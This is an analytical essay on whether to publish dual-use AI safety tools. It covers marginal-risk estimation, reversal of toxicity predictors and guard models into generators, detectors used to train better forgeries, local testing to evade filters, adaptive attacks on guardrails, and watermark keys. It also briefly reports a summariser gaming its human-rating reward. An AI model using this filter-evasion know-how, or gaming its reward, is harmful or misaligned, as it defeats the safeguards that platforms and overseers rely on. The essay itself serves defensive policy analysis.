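A list of technical features is a poor way to judge a tool because the harm depends on who runs the software, on whose machine and with whose permission. The 2017 changes helped by taking some of those facts into account. Bratus and colleagues had proposed going further by controlling software that secretly sends data from a computer without the informed permission of the user or administrator. That definition describes spyware much better, though it would miss a program that finds flaws and writes exploits but sends no data out.

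Permission is also of limited help in deciding whether to publish a tool. A company can ask a customer how they plan to use the software, but a developer who releases it publicly cannot check each user's purpose and has to judge what the release would allow people to do.

### Five questions about a component

Five questions cover the main ways in which a component of a defensive tool can help someone do harm:

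1. Can someone reverse its output, as researchers did when they used a toxicity predictor to design poisonous molecules?
2. Does holding a copy help someone evade it, for instance by testing disguised messages until one gets through?
3. Can someone aim it at other targets, as a government could by giving a guard model a policy against dissent?
4. Does it raise the general capability of AI systems as well as their safety?
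5. Does it disclose something sensitive, such as a flaw that nobody has repaired?

A developer has to answer these questions separately for each component. The answers only identify how harm could happen, and an imaginative enough reviewer will answer "yes" at least once for almost any tool, so the developer still has to estimate how much harm the release would add.

### Measuring marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of releasing a model's weights. An analyst should:

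1. identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have;
2. establish how much of this harm happens already;
3. describe the existing defences;
4. look for evidence that open models add to the harm;
5. consider how easily defenders could respond;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

They then checked seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six had left some of these steps incomplete. The gaps didn't make those six wrong, but they meant that the six had not shown an increase in risk.

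Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open models for finding software vulnerabilities as low, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open models made such images much easier for non-experts to produce, people had already suffered harm, and good defences were hard to find. The added harm was very different in the two cases, even though the developers had given up control over their weights in the same way.

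The first of these ratings is now out of date. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated vulnerability detection with open models. They also assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools. Otto's WordPress flaw shows how much free models have improved since then, and the defenders' advantage now depends partly on companies such as OpenAI restricting access to their best vulnerability finders. Kapoor and colleagues' method still works, but somebody has to repeat the analysis as the tools improve.

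The judgement also depends on what the tool is compared with. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights that were already public. The risk from a vulnerability finder could meet the first two conditions but not the third if somebody had released a similar model a month earlier.

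This creates a problem when many developers release tools in turn. Suppose each developer publishes whenever a release would raise an attacker's chance of success by less than one percentage point. Ten releases could then raise it by almost ten points without any developer breaking the rule. NTIA warned that the existence of one unsafe open model does not make it wise to distribute another. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) suggests that researchers should ignore the likelihood that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

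Developers should measure a tool's benefits against the same baseline as its risks. If releasing a guard model adds little danger because attackers can already download something similar, it usually adds little benefit too, because defenders can download the similar model as well.

NTIA concluded in July 2024 that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions in the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, but it warned that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so they may not be able to prove that a release is dangerous until after it has happened.

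### Whether publication favours attack or defence

Scholars of international relations use the offence-defence balance to compare how easy it is to attack and to defend. Shevlane and Dafoe used it to consider when publishing research would help attackers more than defenders.

Shevlane and Dafoe considered whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they could put it to use. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. This range of skill, which they call the "Goldilocks zone", differs between parts of a release. A scientific insight helps experts who nearly had it already, code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

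The same reasoning applies to defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that large platforms can often develop defences without anyone else's research. A small platform that could run a filter but not build one has much more to gain from that research.

It also matters to defenders whether a good defence exists and how easily it can spread. A programmer can often write a patch for a software vulnerability within weeks and send it to millions of computers automatically. Flaws in physical locks are usually harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks.

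Shevlane and Dafoe argued that misuse of AI is often harder to fix than a software flaw, because it exploits habits that people cannot easily give up. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no software patch can stop employees from recognising their boss by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, although they did not count benefits outside security, such as scientific progress.

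Shevlane and Dafoe were partly replying to researchers who had borrowed the norms of software security to defend publishing AI models. Their argument does not transfer directly to safety tools, because many of these tools are themselves the defence that needs to spread. But they also recognised that defensive knowledge can help attackers, since a detector's design may show how to avoid it. Software security may also have become a weaker example. The advantage of quick patching depends on defenders repairing flaws about as fast as others find them, and Anthropic's backlog of unreviewed flaws makes that doubtful.

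Later work has not settled whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that attackers often have a natural advantage, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. Kapoor and colleagues accept that an attacker needs only one flaw, but point out that defenders have better access to their own systems and can monitor them for signs of attack. Both points are reasonable, and which matters more probably depends on the system. For example, a bank with a security team can make better use of its access than a volunteer who maintains a small program.

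Corsi and colleagues list six factors that affect the balance between attackers and defenders: a system's raw capability, who can access it, how easily people can adapt it, how its developer releases it, what safeguards it has, and the society around it. They also note that one system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. The list is useful for checking an assessment for omissions, but the factors are not weighted, so two people could agree on every factor and still disagree about whether to publish.

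### A simple model of net value

It can help to put the considerations into a single formula:

Net value = D·b − A·r·L

In this model, publishing a tool is worthwhile if D × b − A × r × L is positive. D is the number of defenders who adopt the tool, and b is the loss each avoids by using it. A is the number of attackers who try to use it, r is how much it raises each attacker's chance of success, and L is the loss from a successful attack.

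Suppose that 2,000 organisations adopt a tool and each avoids losses of $10,000, for a total benefit of $20 million. Suppose also that 100 attackers try to use it, each with probability r of success, and that a successful attack costs $5 million. The expected harm is $500 million multiplied by r, so the release breaks even when r is 4%.

Suppose instead there are only five attackers, but a successful attack costs $10 billion. The expected harm is then $50 billion multiplied by r, and the release breaks even when r is 0.04%. The table adds a third case, a filter for nuisance messages, where there are many abusers but each does little damage. All these numbers are invented.

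| Case | Benefit, D·b | Attackers, A | Loss per success, L | Break-even r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cybercrime | $20 million | 100 | $5 million | 4% |
| Catastrophic attack | $20 million | 5 | $10 billion | 0.04% |
| Nuisance messages | $20 million | 1,000 | $1,000 | None: the benefit is greater even at 100% |

These results depend mainly on how severe a successful attack is. The catastrophic case has a twentieth as many attackers as the first case, but each success does 2,000 times as much damage, so the tolerable increase in risk is 100 times smaller. To make up for that, the tool would have to help 100 times as many defenders, or 200,000 organisations.

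There is reason to be wary of rules that restrict only likely harms, because catastrophic misuse could outweigh a tool's benefit even if it were very improbable. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) quotes a principle from the Montréal Declaration, a set of commitments on responsible AI, which advises restricting access when misuse endangers public health or safety and is highly probable. A developer who followed it literally might publish a tool whose misuse would be catastrophic but improbable.

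The hardest term to estimate is r. A developer can roughly estimate the other terms by counting downloads, surveying users about the losses they avoided and looking up the costs of past attacks. Estimating r requires comparing what attackers achieve with and without the tool, and attackers rarely take part in experiments. Researchers can ask other people to attempt harmless substitutes for an attack, but they need many more attempts to rule out lower success rates. Even if every attempt failed, it would take about 75 attempts to be 95% confident that the true success rate was below 4%, and about 7,500 to be equally confident that it was below 0.04%.

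A best guess that r is zero isn't enough either. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the tool doesn't help attackers and a 10% chance that it raises their success rate by one percentage point. The expected increase is 0.1 percentage points. In the catastrophic case, that means an expected harm of $50 million, more than twice the benefit, even though the tool is probably harmless.

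The model leaves out repeated attempts by the same attacker and any new attackers the release might attract. It treats b as positive, but a filter that gives a platform false confidence could increase its losses. It gives a single answer for a decision that lasts indefinitely, although better defences might later reduce r and further changes to the published weights might raise it. It also assigns a monetary value to harms, such as deaths or the persecution of dissidents, that many people would not want to trade against money. I would not take its output at face value, but it shows which disagreements affect the decision.

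### Whether a difference of degree is enough

Some writers doubt that any tool can be purely defensive. Corsi and colleagues say that, with some exceptions, advanced AI systems are inherently dual-use, because the same pattern recognition that detects an attack can help an attacker avoid detection. If they are right, a commons limited to tools with no harmful use would contain very few tools.

But policy rarely needs such a strict standard. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals it controls into three schedules, from those with few or no uses besides weapons to those that industry uses on a large scale, and applies different rules to each. The US policy on pathogens picked out research "of concern" in a field where almost everything could be dual-use. ARIA, a British research funder, similarly separates open work from governed work.

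Chemicals are easier to sort than software, though, because a chemical keeps its properties after it is classified, while users can retrain a published model to do something its developer never tested. Executive Order 14110 dealt with this by including models that people could easily modify to become dangerous, which still requires someone to judge what counts as easy.

People will also disagree about where to draw the line. Whittlestone and Ovadya trace many disputes over publication to different beliefs about how serious the risks are, whether restrictions work, and whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon. They add that restriction risks concentrating control over AI in a few wealthy organisations. Better evidence could narrow some of these disagreements, but people who value openness for its own sake may still object to restrictions.

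A difference of degree is enough for policy when the possible harm is small. In the nuisance-message case, nobody needs to measure r, because the benefit outweighs the harm even if every abuser succeeds. Tools like this are the best candidates for open release. For a tool that could contribute to a catastrophe, the acceptable increase in risk may be too small for any practical experiment to detect, and calling the tool "mostly defensive" does not help much. Measurement is most useful between these extremes, where the acceptable increase is a few per cent and a study of ordinary size could change the decision.

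The limit on harm has to hold for every use of the tool, including those its developer did not intend. A filter for nuisance messages passes easily if only spammers might misuse it. But if a government could give the same filter a list of banned opinions and run it on a whole country's messages, $1,000 is no longer a sensible estimate of L.

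## Detectors, tests and hazard data used to build what they detect

A tool that scores how harmful something is can guide a search for harmful things as well as safe ones. Drug developers use toxicity predictors to avoid poisonous molecules, but somebody could use the same predictors to find them. The predictors' accuracy is useful for both purposes, so this misuse does not require them to contain a flaw or a secret.

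### How a score becomes an objective

A search of this kind needs a generator to propose candidates and a scorer to rate them. Suppose each candidate has a usefulness u and a hazard h, both between 0 and 1. A developer who wants useful and safe candidates ranks them by u − h, while someone who wants dangerous ones ranks them by u + h.

| Candidate | u | h | u − h | u + h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
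| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 1.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Candidate A comes first under the original ranking and B under the reversed one. A would also come first on usefulness alone, so the second person ends up with B because of the hazard score.

Ranking only chooses among candidates that already exist. A developer can also use the score to train the generator, so that it produces high-scoring candidates more often. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper on training language models with human ratings, gives a formula for the best result of a common training method:

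p(y) ∝ q(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here q(y) is how often the original generator produces candidate y, p(y) is how often the trained one does, and r(y) is the candidate's score. β controls how closely the trained generator must match the original. Suppose the original generator produces A, B and C equally often, and β is 0.25. Training on u − h reduces B's share of the output from 33% to about 2%, while training on u + h raises it to about 93%.

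A bug in OpenAI's code once accidentally reversed a model's objective by flipping the sign of the reward while the researchers were asleep. They had told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that. Flipping a reward usually produces gibberish, but the bug also changed the penalty for straying from ordinary language, so the text stayed fluent.

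### The toxicity study

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known deliberate reversal. A Swiss conference on arms control had asked a small company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to talk about how people might misuse AI in drug discovery. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the company's researchers said they had never thought about this before.

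The company already had a model that predicted toxicity and a program that proposed new molecules. In normal use the program penalised predicted toxicity, which steered it towards safer medicines. For the conference, the researchers rewarded toxicity instead. In less than six hours the program produced 40,000 molecules that scored above the threshold they had set. These included a known nerve agent and new molecules predicted to be more toxic than it. The researchers withheld the operational details.

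King's College London describes the molecules as "highly toxic", but the toxicity of the new ones was only predicted. Nobody made or tested any of them, and the study didn't show that anybody could manufacture them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug discovery, says the researchers showed how easily the program could be redirected and how many candidates it then produced, but not that those candidates were poisonous.

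The known nerve agent is still some evidence that the scores were informative. Urbina and colleagues reported that it was not in their training data, so the program had not simply repeated an example.

Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, call the result a wake-up call. They also note that the Chemical Weapons Convention already bans any such molecule as a weapon, including new ones, and that an attacker would find it easier to make an established chemical weapon than to work out how to make a new one. One of the paper's four authors also worked on the toxicity study, which makes this caution more convincing. Brackmann and colleagues also recall the fear that 3D printing would let people get round export controls on weapons equipment, which had not happened by 2022.

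### Detectors that train better forgeries

Detectors of synthetic media estimate the probability that a computer generated an image, video or recording. A forger can train a generator to lower that estimate. Generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014, use the same idea by training a generator and a detector against each other.

In *RealGen*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used modern detectors to train an image generator, aiming to remove the smooth, oily skin that makes many generated portraits look artificial. They started with FLUX.1-dev, an open-weight image model, and rewarded it when two detectors rated its pictures as real. One detector looked for visible faults such as badly drawn hands, and the other for statistical traces that people cannot see. A further reward kept the pictures faithful to the user's request. In a separate stage, they trained a language model to add detail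 to short requests.

They then tested the pictures on scorers that were not used in training. One was Effort, another detector, whose score is the average probability it gives that a picture is real. GPT-5 rated single pictures and compared generated pictures with real photographs. PickScore and HPSv2.1, which appear in the table for comparison, predict which pictures people will like.

| Reward used in training | Effort | GPT-5 rating | Preferred to a real photograph |
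|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1-dev) | 14.9 | 43.0 | 12.6% |
| PickScore | 12.8 | 45.2 | 23.0% |
| HPSv2.1 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 19.1% |
| Detectors | 31.7 | 92.8 | 43.4% |
| Detectors, with rewritten requests | 38.4 | 96.7 | 50.2% |

Training the generator against detectors worked much better than training it against predictors of human taste, and the improvement carried over to scorers not used in training. But GPT-5 supplied two of the three measures, so the 50.2% figure shows only that GPT-5 could not tell the pictures from photographs, and people might still be able to. Effort, the only independent detector, still gave the best pictures an average 62% chance of being fake. The training took about 230 steps on eight high-end graphics processors, which a small company could afford.

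It is less clear that RealGen depended on the detectors being published. Several members of its team had helped to build them, so the team could have used them anyway. Outsiders would have needed a copy or some other way to obtain scores.

A fixed detector also becomes less useful to a forger as training goes on, because the generator can learn to exploit the detector's blind spots without becoming more realistic. *AdaGen* (2026) addresses this problem in ordinary image generation by training a new scorer alongside the generator, using real pictures and the generator's own output. The scorer keeps adapting and needs no human ratings. A forger who can do this has less need of a published detector.

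### Guard models as a reward

Developers can use a guard model's score as a reward to train another model to avoid prohibited content. Reversing the reward would train that model to produce the content. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a user could get the same effect by rewriting the policy.

Most documented uses are defensive. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a language model to write questions that would provoke offensive replies from a chatbot, using a classifier of offensive text to supply the reward. Questions written without this training drew offensive replies less than 4% of the time, while the most aggressive training raised the figure to over 40%. The researchers wanted to find the chatbot's weaknesses before its users did, but an attacker could use the same procedure.

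A guard model helps a generator more when its output is more detailed. If it returns only "allowed" or "not allowed", and nearly every candidate gets the same label, the generator has little to learn from. A probability is more helpful because it shows whether a small change brought the candidate closer to the goal. People who download open weights can usually obtain that probability.

For most of the content that guard models cover, though, using a guard to train a harmful generator is a roundabout way to do harm. Someone who wants abusive text can download one of the many open models without safeguards. A guard would help more in a field where those models perform badly and the guard could reliably recognise a good answer. But most guards recognise dangerous subjects rather than good answers. A guard may correctly flag instructions for making a weapon without being able to tell whether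 they would work, so a generator trained with it might learn only to sound dangerous.

### Tests and hazard data as training material

A test of dangerous capabilities usually contains tasks and a way of scoring the answers. A developer can use both to train a model, by letting it attempt the tasks many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed.

How much a test helps someone build what it detects depends on the kind of test. A few thousand multiple-choice questions contain few facts that aren't in a textbook, and a model can learn the answers without being able to do anything new. Practical exercises are more useful. Security teams train with "capture the flag" exercises, and developers use them to test AI systems. The player has to break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden string, which a program can check immediately without a human marker.

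Terry Yue Zhuo and colleagues (2025) turned 658 capture-the-flag security exercises into a training environment in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*. They trained models on just 486 successful attempts and reported gains of up to 11.6 percentage points on three public security benchmarks. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with this kind of exercise, since the benchmarks use it too. Still, the result suggests that training on a modest collection of practical tests can improve the ability they measure. The team aimed to help defenders find flaws, but the same training would probably help attackers too.

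Hazard data can also have effects well beyond its subject. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) studied a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train other models to give better ones. The reward model was trained on 1,000 pairs of answers to questions from a single domain, with the harmful answer in each pair marked as better. This inverted its preferences in seven other domains as well. The effect was more complete than when the same data was used to train the language model that the reward model was built from.

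Someone who only wants to reverse a score does not need such data, because changing the score's sign is easier. The result matters more for shared safety data. A data set that teaches models to prefer harmless answers would teach them to prefer harmful ones if someone swapped the labels, and 1,000 pairs is not many. A malicious contributor might also slip swapped pairs into a shared data set, making every scorer trained on it less reliable.

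### Why a public test stops measuring

Publishing a test also makes it less accurate, even if nobody misuses it. People copy the questions onto websites, and developers collect text from those websites to train their models. A model may then recall an answer that it couldn't have worked out. Suppose a test has 200 questions, and a model can work out the answers to 60% of questions of that kind. If it has memorised the answers to 50 of the 200, it will score 70%.

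On most tests, a model trained on the published questions looks more capable than it is. On a test of dangerous capabilities, memorised answers make it look more dangerous than it is, which could lead a developer to restrict it needlessly. But a developer could also train a model to refuse the published questions, and this error is worse because the model would look safe even if it still answered similar questions in different words.

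A common remedy is a private split, in which the test builder publishes some questions to show what the test involves and keeps the others for the official scores. Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge worked roughly like this. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (2021) describes how teams built their detectors with videos that Facebook had filmed and altered, but competed for a $1 million prize on data from the platform's real users. Facebook reported that the best detector on the public videos was right about 83% of the time, while the winner was right about 65% of the time on the hidden ones. The hidden videos were also of a different kind, so memorisation may not explain the gap. Either way, the public score would have given platforms too much confidence.

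Keeping test questions private also has drawbacks. Outsiders cannot check the questions for mistakes and have to trust whoever runs the test. The questions also may not stay private, because testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers requires sending them to those servers, where the developer could record them. Test builders can write new questions regularly, but writing them for dangerous capabilities requires experts, who are scarce.

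Another remedy is to mark every file of the test with a long random string, often called a canary, that appears nowhere else. A developer can then search the training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it was probably trained on the files. BIG-bench, a large public test of language models, included a canary. OpenAI still accidentally mixed parts of BIG-bench into GPT-4's training data, and left the test out of its reported results when it discovered this in 2023.

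Marker strings work only if the developer cooperates. They fail when somebody copies a question without the string, translates it or discusses the answer in a forum. They don't stop a person who wants to train a model on hazardous material, and could help that person find it.

### How much a public scorer adds

One objection is that anyone able to use a scorer this way could train one. The cases above give this some support. Urbina and colleagues worked with public data, members of the RealGen team had built their own detectors, and *AdaGen* learned its scorer during training. If the data is public, withholding the finished scorer may only delay a skilled attacker.

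*Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2026) groups attackers by skill into ordinary people with no special knowledge, committed individuals or small groups with some equipment, and states. A state can collect its own data and train its own models, and an ordinary person probably could not use a toxicity predictor or the molecules it picked out. A public predictor therefore helps committed individuals and small groups most, the same pattern Shevlane and Dafoe described for published research in general.

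The scorer also has to help with a step the attacker finds difficult. Campbell and colleagues describe chemical misuse as a chain of steps in which an attacker has to choose a method, then design, manufacture, test and deploy a substance. Failure at any step stops the attack. A predictor helps with design, so it makes little difference if design was not the obstacle.

Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of completing the design and a 1% chance of completing everything after it. The chance of overall success is 0.5%, and a perfect scorer could raise it only to 1%, because the later steps are the main obstacle. If the design were the main obstacle, with a 1% chance of completing it and a 50% chance of completing the rest, the same scorer would raise overall success from 0.5% to 50%.

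This weakens the objection that a public scorer is dangerous but does not eliminate it. An increase of half a percentage point is more than ten times the break-even figure of 0.04% in the earlier example of a catastrophic attack. The later steps may also become easier. According to King's College London, the researchers warned that many companies offer to synthesise chemicals, with few checks on what they make. If so, some of the protection from the later steps depends on how careful suppliers are.

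Forging an image doesn't require a comparable series of steps, because once a generator has produced a convincing picture, the forger only has to send it to somebody. Using a detector to improve the picture therefore helps with most of the technical work, although the forger may still need an audience that trusts the source.

### When reversal is a serious risk

Using a safety tool to build what it detects is most dangerous when the tool scores candidates accurately, searching through them takes few resources, and success would cause severe harm. If one of these conditions clearly isn't met, the risk is usually much smaller.

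Accuracy matters because a search exploits any difference between the score and the real goal. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, researchers used human ratings to train a model to write good summaries. The model learned to copy whole sentences, which made up 71% of its sentences on one set of texts and 98% on another. The raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones. An attacker who searches with a flawed hazard score faces the same problem and may end up with thousands of candidates that score highly but do nothing.

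To help an attacker, a scorer must be accurate on the extreme cases the attacker wants. Developers should not assume that leaving those cases out of the training data makes a scorer safe to publish. Campbell and colleagues removed the highest-scoring tenth of a chemical data set, and then the highest-scoring half, and in neither case did the trained model become less accurate on molecules of the kind they had removed. They were predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fatty substances, so the result may not carry over to toxicity.

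A search is fast when a computer can check each candidate. If every promising candidate needs a laboratory experiment, the search becomes slow and expensive, and the attacker may give up or attract attention. A toxicity predictor is therefore less dangerous than it seems from the figure of 40,000 molecules. Chemists also need accurate toxicity predictions to avoid making something poisonous by mistake.

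A spam filter does not meet the severity condition, because better spam does little harm. Detectors of synthetic media are harder to judge. The fakes they look for range from misleading advertisements to forged statements by a head of government, and a platform cannot use a detector that nobody will share.

Practical security tests probably come closest to meeting all three conditions. A scorer that runs an attack on a practice system does not have to predict whether the attack will work, and it can check thousands of attempts without human help. This is fairly harmless in a classroom exercise that uses a flaw everybody has already repaired. The same scoring program is much more dangerous when somebody connects it to a copy of software that hospitals or power companies still use.

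## Defences that attackers can study before an attack

A published filter can also help people who only want to get past it, not reverse its scores. They can run their own copy and, without anyone noticing, test disguised messages until one gets through. A company that keeps its filter on its own servers can log each user's attempts and block anyone who tries too often. It can also use the log to repair the filter for every customer at once.

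### How much unlimited testing helps

Suppose a filter misses 2% of harmful messages. A hosted service allows 10 tries before it bans an account, while an attacker with a local copy can make 10,000. If every try has the same chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of finding at least one miss in n tries is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

The attacker's chance of finding a message the filter misses is about 18% with 10 tries and practically 100% with 10,000. Finding one would take 50 tries on average, so an attacker with a local copy that checked ten messages a second would usually succeed within seconds. The table repeats the calculation for better filters and for an attacker who opens 20 accounts with the hosted service.

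| Miss rate | 10 tries (one hosted account) | 200 tries (20 hosted accounts) | 10,000 tries (local copy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 98% | Practically 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% | Practically 100% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 9.5% |

A ban therefore gives little protection if new accounts are cheap. The company also can't make its limit very strict, because filters block innocent messages too. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, an ordinary user would have ten messages blocked after sending about 1,000.

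The formula assumes that each try is independent, which could make its estimate too low or too high. Attackers who learn from each result will do better than it predicts. But the filter's misses may all be of one kind, such as abuse in a dialect it handles badly, and then repeated tries help less than it predicts. In the extreme case, 2% of attackers have a message that always gets through and the other 98% have one that never does. More tries then don't raise the chance of success above 2%, so a local copy of the filter doesn't help attackers.

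A message that gets past an attacker's local copy of the filter also has to get past the real target, which may use a newer version or add other checks, and the disguised message still has to make sense to the person who receives it. A platform that runs a published filter can still count attempts on its own service and ban the users who make them, but it gets no warning from practice attempts made on a local copy.

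### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers faced a similar problem in the nineteenth century. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, wrote that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a short secret that the sender and receiver share. This is now called Kerckhoffs's principle. An army can replace a key overnight, but it can hardly hide the design of a cipher that thousands of soldiers use, or replace that design quickly after a leak.

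Security researchers call relying on a hidden design "security by obscurity", and most of them think poorly of it. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) trace the long argument over it and ask what AI developers can learn from it. They accept that hiding a design can make an attack harder and is reasonable as one layer of defence among several, but they object to relying on it because that can give a false sense of security. They also argue from decades of experience that secrecy tends to weaken designs, because outsiders cannot point out the faults.

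Cryptographers now invite attacks before they trust a cipher. When NIST, the US standards agency, holds a contest to choose a new cipher, entrants must publish a full description so that anyone can try to break it. But publication alone doesn't make a system secure, as the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL showed.

Organisations that published anonymised data learned from attacks only after the records were public and could not be withdrawn. In the 1990s and 2000s, companies and public bodies released records, including film-viewing histories, after removing names and other details. Researchers showed that they could still identify people, and eventually found that no anonymisation technique was perfect. Critics had voiced doubts earlier, but organisations took the risk seriously only after seeing working attacks. The research helped lead to differential privacy, which allows precise calculations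 about some of these risks.

### Whether the principle carries over to learned filters

A good cipher has two features that a guard model lacks. The first is a secret key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an attacker making a billion billion guesses a second would need about 10 trillion years to try them all. Unlimited private testing is therefore no practical use to the attacker. The second feature is a safety margin that mathematicians have proved, or that many skilled people have tried and failed to reduce.

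Anyone who has a guard model's weights can see how it will label any message. Its developer can retrain it, but this is much slower than changing a cryptographic key, and the new version may repeat many of the old mistakes. A platform could keep some settings secret, such as the threshold for blocking a message or the written policy it gives to gpt-oss-safeguard. These are weak substitutes for a key, because an attacker can often guess roughly what the platform forbids, and its users have a reasonable claim to know the rules.

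Defenders also cannot rely on a filter's measured miss rate as a safety margin. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable guard models on 1,445 prompts. The best model overall correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% of new ones. Young suspects that developers trained their models on the benchmark prompts. If most of the errors on new prompts were misses, an attacker would need only one or two tries, so a ban after ten tries would stop almost nobody.

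Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that none of 12 published defences withstood determined attackers who adapted to them. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reported only a modest weakening in a smaller test. The system in the second study also had a mathematically proven rule that hostile text could not authorise an action. All 12 attempts to break this rule failed, but the proof is the main evidence for it, since 12 attempts would be weak evidence alone. Protections of this sort come much closer to Kerckhoffs's standard, but they cover only what somebody can specify exactly, and nobody has an exact specification of "abusive".

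Hall and colleagues also point out that developers often train an AI system to do well on some measure, and that people who know the measure can learn to satisfy it without doing what it was meant to encourage. They know of no good parallel in security, where full knowledge of a system does not in itself make it less useful. They still think openness about such measures has important benefits, because nobody can properly understand the system without knowing the measures.

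Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a learned filter is a poor choice for a platform's only defence, whether or not the filter is public. The principle does not show that publishing such a filter is safe. A platform that assumes attackers will study its filter has reason to add other protections, such as limits on new accounts and human review of complaints.

### A public method with a secret key

Some watermarks separate the method from the key much as a cipher does. Google's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe in full, hides a pattern in the text that a language model writes. The model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and there are often several reasonable choices for the next one. SynthID-Text influences the choice as follows:

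1. A program combines a secret key with the last few tokens to produce a seed, a number that looks random to anybody without the key.
2. The seed assigns a score of 0 or 1 to every token that might come next.
3. The model draws several candidates according to its usual probabilities, and the program compares them in pairs. The higher score wins, and ties are settled at random.
4. The winners meet in further rounds with new scores until one token is left.

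Anyone with the key can later recalculate the scores and average them. In ordinary text about half the scores are 1, and in watermarked text the share is higher. Suppose there is only one round and the two candidates are always different. The winner scores 1 unless both candidates scored 0, so the chance of a 1 is three in four. A watermarked text of 200 tokens would then have about 150 ones. An ordinary text of the same length would have about 100, and chance would usually shift that total by only about seven.

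Real text gives a weaker signal in each round, because both candidates are often the same token. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds to collect more evidence. The method works poorly where only one answer is right, as in a list of dates, because there are few plausible tokens to choose between.

Google published the method and code for adding and detecting its text watermark. Its documentation, *SynthID*, says each developer chooses a list of random numbers as keys. It warns developers to store their settings "securely and privately", because anyone who had them could easily reproduce the watermark. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind told Axios in *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) that developers could "introduce their own private key" to identify their own models' text.

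Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that, to comply with the EU's AI Act, Claude uses a version of Google's SynthID-Text with Anthropic's own key. Google's release saved a competitor from having to invent a watermark, and neither company gave the other the ability to detect or copy its mark. This is a clear case of an AI developer sharing a safety tool openly while keeping only its key secret.

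The key mainly protects against forgery, in which somebody adds a company's mark to text that its model did not write. It protects much less against removal, even when it stays secret. Google acknowledges that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce a detector's confidence, and says the method is not designed to stop determined adversaries directly. Dathathri and colleagues also list imitation and theft of the watermark as unsolved problems, and neither requires a leaked key. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can also leave the watermark out.

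Other watermarks have no explicit key and rely instead on a trained detector that the developer keeps private. *Position* (2026), a paper about marking three-dimensional scenes, calls this security by obscurity. As with a guard model, attackers can work against the detector directly if it leaks, and even without a leak they may learn to approximate it through repeated use.

### Who can check a watermark

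SynthID-Text uses the same key to create and detect its watermark, so a company cannot publish a complete working detector without also helping forgers. Google's documentation describes three options for developers: keeping the detector private, letting people query it over the internet, or releasing it for download. Google has been cautious with Gemini's text, and said on its developer forum in 2026 that no public tool could check text from its hosted models, although its detection portal accepted images, video and audio.

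Anthropic is also cautious about its text detector, which is in a private preview for organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, along with some business customers, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Anybody, however, can check the signed label that Claude attaches to image files. Digital signatures use a private key for signing and a public key for checking, so the public can verify a label without being able to forge it. But the label is separate from the picture, so a screenshot does not preserve it.

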